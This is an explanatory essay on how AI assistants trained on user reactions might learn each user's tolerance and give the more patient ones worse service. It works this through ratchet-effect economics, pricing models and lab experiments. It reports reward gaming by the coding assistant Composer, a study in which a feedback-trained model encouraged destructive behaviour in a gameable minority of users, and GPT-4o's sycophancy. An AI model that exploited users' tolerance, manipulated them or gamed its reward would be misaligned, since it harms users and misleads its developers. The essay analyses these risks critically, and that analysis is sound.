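# When AI systems learn what users will tolerate and exploit it: lessons from the ratchet effect

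## What it means to learn and exploit a user's tolerance

Many AI assistants and recommenders (the programs that choose which videos, posts or advertisements a person sees) learn from users' reactions, and they can learn how much a given user will put up with. A system may then exploit the more tolerant users by showing them more advertisements, charging them higher prices or doing less careful work for them. Economists have studied the same structure since the 1980s as the ratchet effect, in which one party shows that it can bear more and the other later demands more.

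Ruth and Daniel each ask the same AI assistant to summarise a forty-page lease, and both get the same mediocre answer, which covers the first half well and rushes through the rest. Ruth writes back that the clauses on repairs are missing. Daniel notices this too, but he is busy, so he looks up the clauses himself and asks his next question. The company trains the assistant on such reactions, counting Ruth's complaint against the answer and Daniel's next question slightly in its favour. The training also favours answers that use less computing time, as thin summaries do. Some months later, Ruth gets thorough summaries and Daniel gets thin ones. Nobody at the company decided on this, and Daniel can't easily find out because he never sees Ruth's answers.

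Ruth and Daniel are invented, but parts of their story already exist. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding assistant, Composer, on users' behaviour. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor compares versions partly by whether the assistant's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. The second measure doesn't distinguish dissatisfied users who keep quiet from satisfied ones.

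Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) built a research system that explicitly treats silence as approval, described in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*. Their assistant scores each of its answers by the user's next message. Words such as "incorrect" or "redo" lower the score, and "thanks" or "continue" raise it, on the assumption that a user who carries on without correcting anything was probably content. The scores feed into a lasting record for each user. Hao and colleagues wanted to spare people from repeating their preferences in every session, and the system did reduce user effort in tests with simulated users. It does not use what it learns about a user's patience to do less work. That last step remains a prediction, because no experiment found so far shows the whole sequence in a deployed assistant.

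Tolerance here means how much cost, delay, advertising or poor service a user accepts before objecting or leaving. Daniel has more of it than Ruth, at least with summaries. A concession is an observable act of acceptance, such as paying, staying, approving or not complaining, that the user would have preferred not to make. The system can record the act, but it has no direct way to record the reluctance. Daniel, who minded but said nothing, would leave the same record as a third user who said nothing because they only wanted to know the rent and found it on the first page.

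Users' reactions are hard to learn from even when they speak up, and their silence presumably carries even less information. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two large collections of real conversations with chatbots. Users' follow-up messages were useful for understanding when and why they give feedback, but less useful as training material. Using the content of those messages in training improved a model's performance on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

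A type, a term from economics, is a lasting trait that the user knows and the system does not, such as tolerance or willingness to pay. In the setting where economists first worked out the problem, the type was a factory's true capacity.

### The ratchet effect in Soviet factories

Soviet planners gave each enterprise an annual output target, and the manager earned a bonus for meeting it. Linz's encyclopedia entry *Ratchet Effect* puts the bonus at 40 to 60 per cent of the manager's monthly salary, with more for beating the target. But the planners also practised what they called planning from the achieved level. An enterprise that beat its target one year got a higher target later, without a matching increase in materials, so a good year made the next bonus harder to earn. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, treated the manager's problem as a trade-off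 over many periods between higher rewards now and more ambitious targets later.

Managers responded by hiding what their factories could produce. According to Linz, some stopped at the target and kept the spare materials for the next plan, or traded them to other firms for cash or favours. Others exceeded the target, left the surplus out of their reports, and stored it or sold it unofficially. By using good results to find out how much a factory could bear, the planners gave managers a reason to avoid good results.

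Economists disagree more than the usual account suggests about how regularly planners raised targets after good performance and managers held back output in response. In 1980 David Granick argued from Soviet statistics that planners did not raise targets in response to performance. *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* (1982) replies to him with East German data, which show planners adjusting targets partly in response to performance, and with a rereading of his Soviet sources. Bain, Miller and colleagues (1987), in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, took the ratchet as given but argued that managers produce below their potential only under certain conditions. The East German data make it reasonable to accept that planners raised targets after good years, but whether managers held back in response has to be checked case by case,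 and the same is true of users.

Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, turned the story into a formal model that depends on three conditions. The firm's productivity stays the same over time, and only the firm can observe it. The firm's output can reveal that productivity. And the planner makes no commitment, meaning a binding promise about how he will later use what he learns now.

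Each condition matters. If a factory's capacity changed at random every year, last year's output would tell the planner nothing about this year's. If strong and weak factories always produced the same amount, he could not use their output to tell them apart. And if he had bound himself to ignore what he learned, managers could produce at full capacity without fear of a higher target. The trait need not start as one side's secret, though. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (Bhaskar, 2013) analyses a job whose difficulty neither the employer nor the worker knows at first, as when a firm installs new machinery. A worker who slacks a little can make the employer think the job is harder than it is, and then profit from easier terms.

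Lack of commitment is the condition one would most like to change, but the Soviet record is discouraging. Freixas and colleagues point out that a planner can still revise his schemes, and that his successor may not feel bound by them. Under perestroika, the reforms of the late 1980s, policy makers lengthened the plan period to five years to relieve the pressure. Linz reports that the ratchet survived, in part because managers' bonuses still depended mainly on the annual target.

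The pattern also occurs outside central planning. Bhaskar lists factory workers in capitalist firms who restrict their output, and sales staff whose quotas rise after a good year. Freixas and colleagues mention the example closest to Daniel's, the zealous and efficient typist who soon has more work than anyone else in the office. Daniel's case seems to meet all three conditions. His patience with poor summaries probably lasts from one month to the next, he reveals it by staying silent, and the company has made him no promise about how it will use the record.

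Daniel's case differs from the Soviet one in two ways. Soviet managers knew about the ratchet and could protect themselves, whereas Daniel doesn't know that his silence has consequences, so he may suffer the rising demands without ever holding back. Also, the planner raised targets on purpose, whereas the process that trains an assistant could produce rising demands without anyone intending it.

### How systems learn from user reactions

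Reinforcement learning adjusts a system so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. A reward is a number that scores how well an output did. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them with its reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated kind more likely and the lower-rated kind less likely. The reward can combine many things, such as whether the answer is correct and safe and whether users like it.

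Users can supply part of the reward without meaning to. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how Cursor uses programmers' acceptances and rejections to train Tab, a model that suggests their next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Other methods train on users' replies. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a yes or a no, gets a whole sentence, and complains. The method compares how likely the model finds each word of its original answer with and without the complaint in its context, and trains on the difference. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) adds the user's long-term conversation history, so that training can tailor the model to individuals. Its experiments used a fixed set of past conversations, but the paper predicts major gains from a model that keeps learning from its users while in service.

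A reward is only a proxy for what developers want, so a model can increase its reward without doing what they want. For example, part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues write that the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply if they had not noticed and changed the reward.

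They also offer a reason for optimism. A model that cheats on a simulated test gets a higher score, but real people trying to get their work done are less forgiving, so each attempt to game the reward becomes something like a bug report. This is a fair point about users in general, but it is weakest for the tolerant users who matter here, because they by definition file fewer bug reports.

The simplest explanation for how one trained model could treat Ruth and Daniel differently is that its output depends on its input, which can include information about the user. In the system that Hao and colleagues built, the language model itself never changes. Each user has two lists of numbers, one that resets every session and one that persists, and these influence which notes about the user's preferences go into the model's prompt. Two people can therefore type the same question and get different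 answers.

A model can also learn to tell users apart from cues in the conversation, without a separate record. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, which resembled therapy, as few as 2 per cent of these users gave gameable feedback, meaning that a system could win their approval in ways that harmed them. The trained model encouraged destructive behaviour in that minority and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It had not been instructed to sort users into groups, but doing so earned the most reward. The experiment shows that training on users' reactions can lead a model to treat them differently. However, this model picked up on a readiness to approve of harmful answers, whereas Daniel does not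 approve of his thin summaries and only fails to object to them.

### Sycophancy, preference shifting and personalisation

Exploiting tolerance differs in the same way from sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they like to hear. The best-known case of sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025 and began to withdraw within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause this, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A sycophantic answer earns a thumbs-up, whereas a system that exploits tolerance only has to avoid a thumbs-down. The two can overlap. If a writer who wanted criticism gets praise and doesn't object, that is a concession like Daniel's.

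Preference shifting changes what the user wants. A recommender might learn to steer people towards outrage because those who acquire a taste for it are easier to keep watching. By contrast, a system can exploit a user's tolerance without changing what the user wants. Daniel, for example, would still like a full summary. The two may become harder to tell apart over time, because someone who has had a year of thin answers may stop expecting better ones, and the system will then have changed the tolerance it was exploiting.

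Ordinary personalisation is the hardest of the three to separate from exploitation, because it uses the same methods and most people welcome it. The preferences Hao and colleagues consider include wanting code in Python or wanting to see each step of an algebra problem. A system that learns these from a user's reactions and acts on them is doing its job. Some patient users may even prefer a slower or plainer service if it costs them less, and a system that gives it to them does not wrong them. Telling such service apart from exploitation requires a separate test that considers more than whether the system treats two users differently.

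A system trained on users' concessions may learn to take more from the users who concede. In a clear case, two users would want the same thing but differ in how much they will put up with. The system would learn this difference from their reactions and then give the more tolerant user worse terms. Giving everyone thin summaries would not count, and neither would giving short answers to people who asked for them.

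## The ratchet effect, worked through

The mechanism is easier to see with prices than with lease summaries, because a price is a single number that a customer either pays or doesn't. Suppose a company offers each customer the same service once in each of two periods. Seventy per cent of customers value the service at 10 each time, and the other 30 per cent value it at 6. A customer's value, or type, stays the same across both periods, and the company knows only the proportion of each type. Serving a customer costs the company nothing, and both sides give the second period half the weight of the first. The company records who bought in the first period and can use that record to set each customer's second price, which economists call behaviour-based price discrimination.

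### Two prices and two periods

A naive user judges each offer on its merits and ignores how their response will affect later offers. If the customers are all naive, the company charges 10 in the first period. The high-value customers buy (assuming people buy when the price equals their value) and the low-value customers refuse, which brings in 0.7 × 10 = 7 per customer. The company now knows everyone's type. In the second period it charges 10 to those who bought and 6 to those who did not. Everyone buys, which brings in 7 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8 per customer, or 4.4 at half weight. The company's total is 7 + 4.4 = 11.4 per customer.

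A strategic user changes present behaviour to get better treatment later. A high-value customer who looks ahead sees that buying now leads to a second price of 10 and no gain in the second period, while refusing leads to a second price of 6 and a gain of 4, which is worth 2 today because second-period gains count at half weight. The customer therefore buys at a first price of p only if 10 − p ≥ 2, so p can be at most 8. At a price of 8, the company earns 5.6 in the first period. The second period runs as before, and the total is 10.0.

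No other first price does better against strategic customers. At a first price of 6, everybody buys, so the company learns nothing, charges everyone 10 in the second period, and earns 6 + 3.5 = 9.5. At a first price above 8, most of the high-value customers hold out, and the company earns 6 at most.

Suppose the company commits to charging 10 in both periods, whatever a customer does. Refusing no longer leads to a discount, so even strategic high-value customers buy both times, and the company earns 7 + 3.5 = 10.5.

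| | First price | Second price | Company earns | Customers keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive customers, tracked | 10 | 10 to buyers, 6 to refusers | 11.4 | 0 |
| Strategic customers, tracked | 8 | 10 to buyers, 6 to refusers | 10.0 | 1.4 |
| Price fixed in advance | 10 | 10 | 10.5 | 0 |

Tracking earns the company 0.9 more per customer than the fixed price if customers are naive, and 0.5 less if they are strategic. If a share s of the high-value customers are naive and the company can't tell which, a first price of 10 earns it 3 + 8.4s, because the strategic ones refuse that price and collect the discount. That exceeds the 10.5 from the fixed price only when s is above about 89 per cent.

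The company does best by promising a fixed price, but that promise does not suit its customers. Low-value customers never get the service, and high-value customers each lose the 2 they could have gained by threatening to refuse. Naive customers are no worse off under tracking than under a fixed price of 10, so whether tracking harms them depends on what the company would have charged without it.

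Records can harm customers if 55 per cent of them have the high value, with the other numbers unchanged. A company without records would now charge everyone 6 in both periods and earn 9.0, since a price of 10 throughout would earn only 8.25. With records and naive customers, it earns 9.6 by charging 10 first and sorting people by their response. Each high-value customer then pays 4 more in each period than they would without records. If customers are strategic, the highest first price that high-value customers would accept is again 8. Sorting people at that price would earn only 8.5, so the company charges everyone 6 and doesn't learn who has the high value.

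Loginova and Taylor (2006), in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, found the same contrast in a richer model, where a buyer's value for the product varies partly by chance from period to period and only the probability of a high value persists. When buyers do not look ahead, the seller sometimes sets a high first price just to learn from the response, even though it loses some sales. Strategic buyers usually make this pointless, because those most likely to value the product highly have the most to hide and are the first to turn down a high price. Buyers may also turn down a low price to show that their value is low. In one equilibrium, the seller prevents this by charging less than the product is worth to any buyer, giving up revenue to avoid learning about them.

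### What a promise is worth

In the example, commitment raises the company's earnings from 10.0 to 10.5. In general, being able to commit can't reduce earnings because, as Freixas and colleagues point out, a planner who can commit could always promise to do exactly what an uncommitted planner would have done.

Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, studied a regulator who deals twice with a firm whose efficiency does not change. A regulator who can commit in advance should offer the best one-period scheme both times, ignoring whatever the firm revealed the first time. Acquisti and Varian (2001), in *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History*, reached the equivalent result for a shop. If customers are rational, their valuations are constant, and the seller can commit to a pricing policy, the seller gains nothing by basing prices on past purchases. A company that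 invests heavily in purchase records presumably thinks that some of these conditions fail. An obvious candidate is the assumption that customers are rational enough to look ahead.

The promise is hard to keep. At the end of the first period, the company knows which customers refused to pay 10 but would gladly pay 6. Breaking the promise would bring in another 1.8 per customer in the next period, and those customers would welcome it. Customers who expect this will not believe the promise, and the company is back at 10.0. Freixas and colleagues suggest further reasons why planners fail to commit. Some may not realise that commitment would help. Planning several periods ahead also takes a lot of work when there are many firms, and even more if the planner expects to learn things from other sources, because the plan must then cover each possible discovery.

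A partial promise can help. Laffont and Tirole cite work by Baron and Besanko in which the regulator promises only to treat the firm fairly in the second period, and the firm promises to stay. Firms of different efficiency can then reveal how efficient they are, which they can't all do when the regulator promises nothing. Rules that limit what a company may do with its records could have a similar effect.

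The content of the promise also matters. The planner in Weitzman's model sets targets by an explicit rule, so he is entirely predictable, but the rule itself weakens the manager's incentive to produce. Suppose a manager earns 60 roubles for each tonne above target, and each year the target moves halfway towards the previous year's output. One extra tonne this year raises next year's target by half a tonne, the following year's by a quarter, and so on. If the manager discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, those higher targets cost him 50 roubles in lost bonuses. The extra tonne is therefore worth only 10 roubles to him, and a manager who would have worked hard for 60 may not do so for 10.

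A system that updates itself by a fixed formula is more like Weitzman's planner than like a seller who breaks promises. Even if its designers published the formula and followed it exactly, users who read it would have reason to hold back if the formula turned each concession into a larger demand.

### Why different types behave alike

Users who hide what they can bear end up behaving like users who can bear less. Economists call this pooling. They call it separation when each type acts differently and so reveals itself. In the model by Freixas and colleagues, a productive firm compares what it loses this year by producing as little as an unproductive firm would with what it gains next year from the easier scheme. The firm reveals itself if the loss is larger and hides if the gain is large enough. In between, it hides only some of the time.

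The pricing example has such a range too. Suppose 70 per cent of customers are again high-value and the company tries a first price of 9. If all the high-value customers bought, the company would offer 6 next time to anyone who had refused, so a high-value customer would do better to refuse. If none of them bought, the company would keep charging 10 to people who refused, and refusing would gain them nothing. In the stable outcome, 25 of every 100 customers buy, all of them high-value, and the other 45 high-value customers refuse along with the 30 low-value ones. The company can earn 450 from those 75 by charging either 10 or 6, so it is willing to choose at random. If it picks each price half the time, high-value customers do equally well by buying or refusing. The company earns 5.75 per customer, little more than half of what it would have earned with a first price of 8.

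So it helps to be generous at the start. Freixas and colleagues show that, where a larger bonus makes hiding more expensive for the productive firm, the planner's best first-year bonus is at least as high as the best bonus in a one-year relationship, and sometimes higher. The cut in the first price from 10 to 8 serves the same purpose. They also describe a harsher method, in which a planner who would keep both kinds of firm running in a one-year relationship can set first-year terms so poor that the unproductive firm produces nothing. The productive firm can then hide only by shutting down too, which is expensive.

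With only two types, a generous enough offer can separate them. Laffont and Tirole studied a case with very many types, where a firm's efficiency can take any value within a range. A regulator pays the firm to carry out a project in each period and observes the project's cost, but not the firm's efficiency or how hard its manager worked. Whatever scheme the regulator offers in the first period, some firms with different efficiencies will make the same choice.

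If they did, the regulator would know exactly how efficient each firm was and would leave it no profit in the second period. But a firm could let its costs rise a little to match those of a slightly less efficient one. It would lose almost nothing in the first period, because small moves away from its best choice barely reduce its profit. In the second period, it would gain in proportion to how much it understated its efficiency. Halving the pretence cuts the loss to about a quarter but the gain only to a half, so a small enough pretence always increases the firm's total profit.

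The regulator could try to stop efficient firms from posing as less efficient ones by paying more for low costs. But then the next most efficient firm would make an extra effort to match those costs, collect the payment, and quit before the demanding second period began. With a finite number of firm types, the regulator may still be able to separate them, but as the number of types grows, separation requires the firms' first-period costs to be absurdly far apart.

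Laffont and Tirole find that when firms differ little, the regulator's best simple scheme is a single cost target for all of them. The efficient firms can then slack off. To limit this, the regulator makes the target demanding, and in the case they work out in detail, the least efficient firms work harder than they would if the regulator knew everything about them. The efficient firms therefore benefit from secrecy partly at the expense of the least efficient. If tolerance varies by small degrees among users, as seems likely, this model is a better guide to strategic users than the example with two values, and we should expect a company to learn rough groupings of users at best.

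### Longer relationships

Most users deal with a service far more than twice. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (2014) gives the plainest version of this longer problem, in which a fishmonger sells one fish a day to one customer, whose private value for a fish is the same every day. The fishmonger can't commit to tomorrow's price, so the customer has to consider what buying today will reveal about that value.

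Each added period increases how much high-value customers lose by revealing what they would pay. In the original example, the high-value customer buys at 8 or less. With a third period, weighted at a quarter, a customer who refuses the first price gets the discount twice, so the highest acceptable first price drops to 7. With endless further periods, the weights on the future add up to 1 and the price drops to 6. If customers are slightly more patient than that, it falls below 6. Low-value customers will then buy as well and refuse the high price that follows, so the company can no longer learn from a first purchase whether a customer is high-value.

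Hart and Tirole (1987), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, analysed repeated sale and rental of this kind. When each period carries more than half the weight of the one before, the seller charges everyone the low price and learns about the buyer only in the last few periods before the relationship ends. In the example, the company would earn 6 per customer in a typical period, compared with 7 if it could commit to a fixed price of 10. The high-value customers, who are patient and look ahead, keep 4 each time, and the low-value customers get the service too.

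A long contract solves only part of the company's problem, because the two sides can agree to change it. If the contract fixes the price at 10, the customer has refused to pay that, and the company would accept 6, both gain by agreeing on a lower price. Hart and Tirole show that the best contract that can be renegotiated in this way leads to an outcome close to that of a monopolist selling a durable good, whose customers delay buying because they expect the price to fall.

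Gerardi and Maestri (2020), in *Dynamic contracting with limited commitment and the ratchet effect*, consider a firm and a worker whose relationship can last forever. The worker's costs are either low or high. In each period the firm offers new terms, which the worker can accept or leave for good. If both sides are impatient enough, the firm learns the worker's type within a limited number of periods, in some cases gradually, with a low-cost worker revealing their type at random. As both sides become very patient, only two outcomes remain. If low-cost workers are rare, the firm offers terms that a high-cost worker would accept, and never learns which type it employs. If they are common, it offers terms that only a low-cost worker would accept, and a high-cost worker quits at once.

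Partial sorting fails for the same reason that Laffont and Tirole's regulator did. A low-cost worker who can pass as high-cost for years will reveal their low costs only for a very large payment, and a high-cost worker would take that payment and leave. Gerardi and Maestri call this "take the money and run". The firm can therefore learn a worker's type only by losing the high-cost worker. If refusal also ended the relationship in the pricing example, the dividing line would be a high-value share of 60 per cent, where charging 10 to high-value customers alone earns as much as charging 6 to everyone.

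The result depends heavily on refusal being final. When Gerardi and Maestri let the firm rehire a worker who has turned down its terms, a wide range of outcomes becomes possible, because each side can later reward or punish the other. The firm can even come arbitrarily close to what it would earn with full commitment. So their main result doesn't show that patient users are always safe from being found out.

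The result also weakens when conditions change. In *Progressive Learning* (Acharya and Ortner, 2017), the value of the work to the employer rises and falls over time, and both sides can see it. Suppose a job costs a worker either 2 or 6, and is worth 10 to the employer in good times and 4 in bad times. Fewer than half of workers have the low cost, so in good times an employer who does not know the worker's cost pays 6. There are two periods. Times are bad in the first, and the second matters twice as much.

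The employer would now like to hire only a low-cost worker. A low-cost worker who accepts reveals their type and will earn no more than their cost next period. One who refuses can still pass as high-cost and earn an extra 4 if the next period is good. If the chance of that is one in four, the pretence is worth 2 × 0.25 × 4 = 2, and a wage of 4 is enough to get the low-cost worker to accept. A high-cost worker refuses that wage, so the employer learns which type the worker is. If the chance of good times is three in four, the pretence is worth 6 and the wage has to be 8, which a high-cost worker would accept too, so the employer can't tell them apart. The employer therefore learns the worker's type in bad times, when good times are less likely to follow and a low-cost worker gains little by pretending.

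In Acharya and Ortner's model, the employer can learn a little about the worker's cost in each slump. If the right kind of slump keeps recurring, the employer eventually knows the cost and captures the whole gain from the relationship. But chance can have permanent effects, as in one of their examples, where business conditions may become permanently good at any time. A low-cost worker who goes through a slump before then reveals their low cost and earns only that cost for the rest of the relationship, while an identical worker who avoids the slump keeps the higher wage. By the same logic, customers should be most willing to reveal what they will tolerate when they expect to have little further use for a service.

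### The assumptions that do the work

The most important assumption is that users look ahead, and they may do so to different degrees. A naive customer acts like one who gives the second period no weight. Suppose the company still weights the second period by half, but its customers weight it by a smaller amount, w. The highest first price they accept is 10 − 4w, and the company earns 11.4 − 2.8w. This beats the fixed price whenever w is below about 0.32. Customers who understand what the company is doing but care much less than it does about the second period are therefore nearly as profitable to track as naive customers.

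The ratchet effect also requires types to last, as a factory's capacity did. Tolerance probably falls somewhere between a fixed trait and a passing mood, as values do in Loginova and Taylor's model. Daniel may be patient with his assistant because he is generally patient, or because he was busy that week.

The company must also be able to use what it learns, and competition can prevent this. In the example, a customer known to value the service at 10 has to pay 10 because nobody else offers it. If a rival would serve that customer at 7, the company could charge no more than 7 in the second period, and revealing the truth would cost the customer much less. Two papers, one by Gerardi and Maestri and one by Acharya and Ortner, cite Kanemoto and MacLeod's finding that competition for experienced workers can weaken the ratchet in this way. Competition helps only people who compare offers. Daniel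 could take his leases to another assistant, but he would first have to notice that his summaries had become thinner.

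## Why users who look ahead hold back, and whether real users do

In the pricing example, the company knew from the start what share of its customers placed a high value on its product. A system that learns from users usually has to infer such things from their responses, and users who realise this can influence what it infers.

### One algorithm and one returning buyer

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies this problem in online advertising. When someone opens a web page, an exchange auctions the advertising space on it. Many of these auctions attract only one bidder, so no rival pushes the price up, and the advertiser either accepts or rejects the seller's minimum price. The same advertiser may want thousands of spaces a day, which gives the seller's pricing algorithm many chances to learn what that advertiser will pay.

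Suppose each space is worth 0.8 to the advertiser, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the algorithm isn't given this value. Standard learning algorithms try different prices and move towards the ones that have earned the most. The algorithm will soon charge close to 0.8 if the advertiser accepts every price up to 0.8, but only about 0.1 if the advertiser refuses everything above 0.1, because higher prices then earn nothing.

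Computer scientists usually judge such an algorithm by its regret, the gap between what it earned and what the best single price would have earned from the same responses. By this measure, the algorithm that ends up charging 0.1 has done well, because this buyer refused everything higher. Amin and colleagues therefore define strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer, one who accepts whenever the price is below the value. They assume the seller announces the algorithm and the buyer then responds in the most profitable way. Over 1,000 rounds, an honest buyer in the example would have paid about 800, so if the algorithm earns 100, its strategic regret is about 700.

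Refusing a good price appeals most to patient buyers. Amin and colleagues therefore weight each round by how much it matters to the buyer, as in the pricing example, and add up the weights. They prove that every pricing algorithm has a strategic regret of at least one-twelfth of that sum against some buyer. Over 10,000 rounds, if each round matters 10 per cent less to the buyer than the one before, the weights add up to 10 and this minimum regret is less than 1, which is trivial. If each round matters 1 per cent less, the minimum is about 8. If the buyer cares equally about every round, it is about 833 and grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

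The proof treats the repeated sales as a single sale. A buyer can always imitate one with a different value and get the prices the algorithm would have offered that buyer. The algorithm therefore works like a menu from which each buyer picks the best item, and no menu lets the seller capture nearly the full value from every possible buyer. For instance, a price low enough for a buyer with a value of 0.2 leaves a buyer with a value of 0.9 a gain of at least 0.7. Against a fully patient buyer, the seller can do no better than repeat the same one-off offer in every round, regardless of the buyer's answers. Acquisti and Varian had reached a similar conclusion for a shop that already knew how its customers' values were distributed.

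The seller could get honest answers by drawing every price at random, whatever the buyer did before. Refusing a price would then do nothing to lower later ones, so the buyer would do best to accept any price below what the item is worth to them. The seller would soon have a good estimate of what the buyer will pay. But if the buyer expected the seller to use that estimate to set later prices, the earlier answers would not have been honest.

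Sellers can still learn from impatient buyers, and advertisers are often impatient. An advertisement for a film, for example, loses most of its value once the film has opened. One of Amin and colleagues' algorithms alternates between test rounds, which try every price in a fixed order, and rounds that charge the price that earned the most in the tests. Buyers have no reason to lie outside the tests, because their decisions there don't affect later prices. Longer tests discourage lying, since a liar has to turn down more good prices.

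Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, found a more efficient deterrent. The natural way to find an honest buyer's value is to keep halving the range, offering 0.5 first and then 0.75 or 0.25. But a buyer with a value of 0.9 can refuse 0.5 once and never be offered a higher price again. A seller could instead start high and lower the price slowly until the buyer accepts, but the paper shows that every such algorithm can lose an amount that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, even against an honest buyer.

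Their own algorithm searches quickly but repeats a refused price for a set number of rounds before lowering it. A buyer who only pretends the price is too high must give up all those purchases to get a lower one. If each round matters 10 per cent less to the buyer than the one before and the algorithm repeats a refused price 50 times, the buyer will lie only when accepting would bring a gain smaller than about a twentieth of the price changes at stake. The seller's regret then exceeds the theoretical minimum only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. However, honest buyers with low values also have to wait 50 rounds for a price they can afford. The method also gives little protection against very patient buyers, who may be willing to give up 50 purchases for a lower price later.

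### Scores that follow a consumer between firms

A consumer's purchases from one company can also affect what other companies charge them, because data brokers turn purchase records into scores and sell them. *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination* (Bonatti and Cisternas, 2019) models a consumer who buys from one firm after another. Each firm sets its price using a score based on imperfect records of the consumer's past purchases. The consumer's willingness to pay changes slowly, so a large purchase now leads to higher prices later.

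Naive consumers always lose from this link, and they lose more when the records are more accurate. Strategic consumers buy less to keep their scores down, so the firm they are buying from has to lower its price.

Argenziano and Bonatti, in *Data Markets with Privacy-Conscious Consumers*, use a model with only two firms, which makes the effect easier to calculate. Suppose the first unit of a product is worth about 16 to the average consumer, and each further unit about 1 less. Production costs nothing. A firm that knows only the average charges 8, and the average consumer buys 8 units. Now suppose a second firm will see this purchase, work out the consumer's willingness to pay, and set its own price to match. If consumers care three-quarters as much about the second purchase as the first, the first firm lowers its price to 6 and the average consumer buys only 6 units.

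At 6 units, one more would be worth 4 more than its price. But buying it would make the consumer look keener, and the second firm would add 2/3 to its price on each of 8 units. The consumer gives that later loss three-quarters weight, so it counts as 4, which cancels the gain, and the consumer stops at 6. The first firm's revenue from the average consumer falls from 64 to 36.

The average consumer gains from this. The second firm charges them 8, as it would without records, and the cut in the first firm's price is worth more to them than the two units they give up. Someone who values the first unit at 24 loses overall, because the second firm now charges them 12. Consumers as a group gain if their average value is high and they don't differ too much. In Bonatti and Cisternas's richer model, tracking also benefits consumers whose willingness to pay is high on average. Such people buy a lot,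 so they gain more from lower prices than they lose when firms can tell them apart.

That result depends on consumers being able to see their scores. *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination* (2022), the two economists' post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, explains why. A consumer who can see their score can recognise an unusually high price and refuse it. One who can't see it has to take a high price as a sign that their score is high and that prices will stay high for some time. They then expect to buy less in future, so they have less reason to protect their score by holding out for a better price today. Firms can therefore make prices respond more strongly to the score, and average prices rise. Strategic consumers, who know that scores exist but can't see their own, can end up worse off than naive ones, who don't know about scores at all. Daniel would be in the same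 position if he learned that his assistant keeps a record of his reactions but couldn't see it.

Firms can also design the score so that consumers hold back less. Bonatti and Cisternas find that firms do best when they commit to a score that gives old purchases more weight than accurate prediction would require. Prices then respond less to each new purchase at first, so consumers hold back less.

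People sometimes want to look keener than they are. In the model by Argenziano and Bonatti, the second firm can also choose the quality of its product. If consumers care enough about quality and the firm can improve it cheaply, the firm offers its keenest customers improvements worth more to them than the increase in price. Consumers who expect this buy more from the first firm to get better treatment from the second. The less certain consumers are about which kind of firm will use their data, the more they lean towards exaggerating, because those who get better terms also buy more units on those terms. A user's reactions to an assistant could be distorted in either direction, depending on whether the user expects the company to respond with better service or with larger demands.

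### Workers and shoppers in experiments

In all these models, people understand that what they do now affects what they will face later, and real people sometimes understand this too. A woman quoted in Stanley Mathewson's 1931 study of American workers said that her only protection against rising expectations was "never to work at anything like full capacity". *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) quotes her and reports a laboratory experiment on the same behaviour.

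Students in France played the roles of firms and able workers, while a computer played less able workers, who made up two-thirds of the workforce. Each firm rented out a food stand on a campus. In the first week the rent was low, and an able worker earned 35 by producing a lot or 22.5 by producing little. The firm saw the output but not the worker's ability, and chose a low or high rent for the next two weeks. An able worker could earn 92.5 in total by holding back at first and then paying the low rent, compared with 69 by producing a lot and then paying the high rent.

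When the game lasted only one week, able workers produced a lot 93 per cent of the time. When they knew that the firm would set a new rent afterwards, they held back 61 per cent of the time. They had good reason to, since firms chose the high rent 98 of the 106 times they saw high output, but only 12 per cent of the time after low output. Still, four of the 14 able workers never held back, and another seemed to choose almost at random.

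Charness and colleagues then introduced competition. When each worker could choose between two firms, able workers produced a lot in the first week every time. Firms chose the high rent after high output in only 30 per cent of cases, and when they did, the worker nearly always rented from the other firm. When each firm could choose between two workers, the able workers produced a lot 88 per cent of the time. Holding back was unlikely to benefit these workers because the firm might rent the stand to someone else before they could enjoy the low rent.

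Both kinds of competition stopped most workers from hiding their ability, but only competition between firms protected them from being charged the high rent as a result. When workers competed with each other, firms still chose the high rent 94 per cent of the time after high output. So if users of a service stop hiding what they will accept, that doesn't show the service treats them well, because they may just have concluded that hiding no longer helps them.

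People also need time to learn to hold back. Charness and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Chaudhuri in which most participants revealed themselves at once and the other side often failed to exploit what they revealed. In another experiment, by Cooper and colleagues, Chinese managers and students held back only after some experience with the game. Charness and colleagues think their simpler design made the incentives easier to understand.

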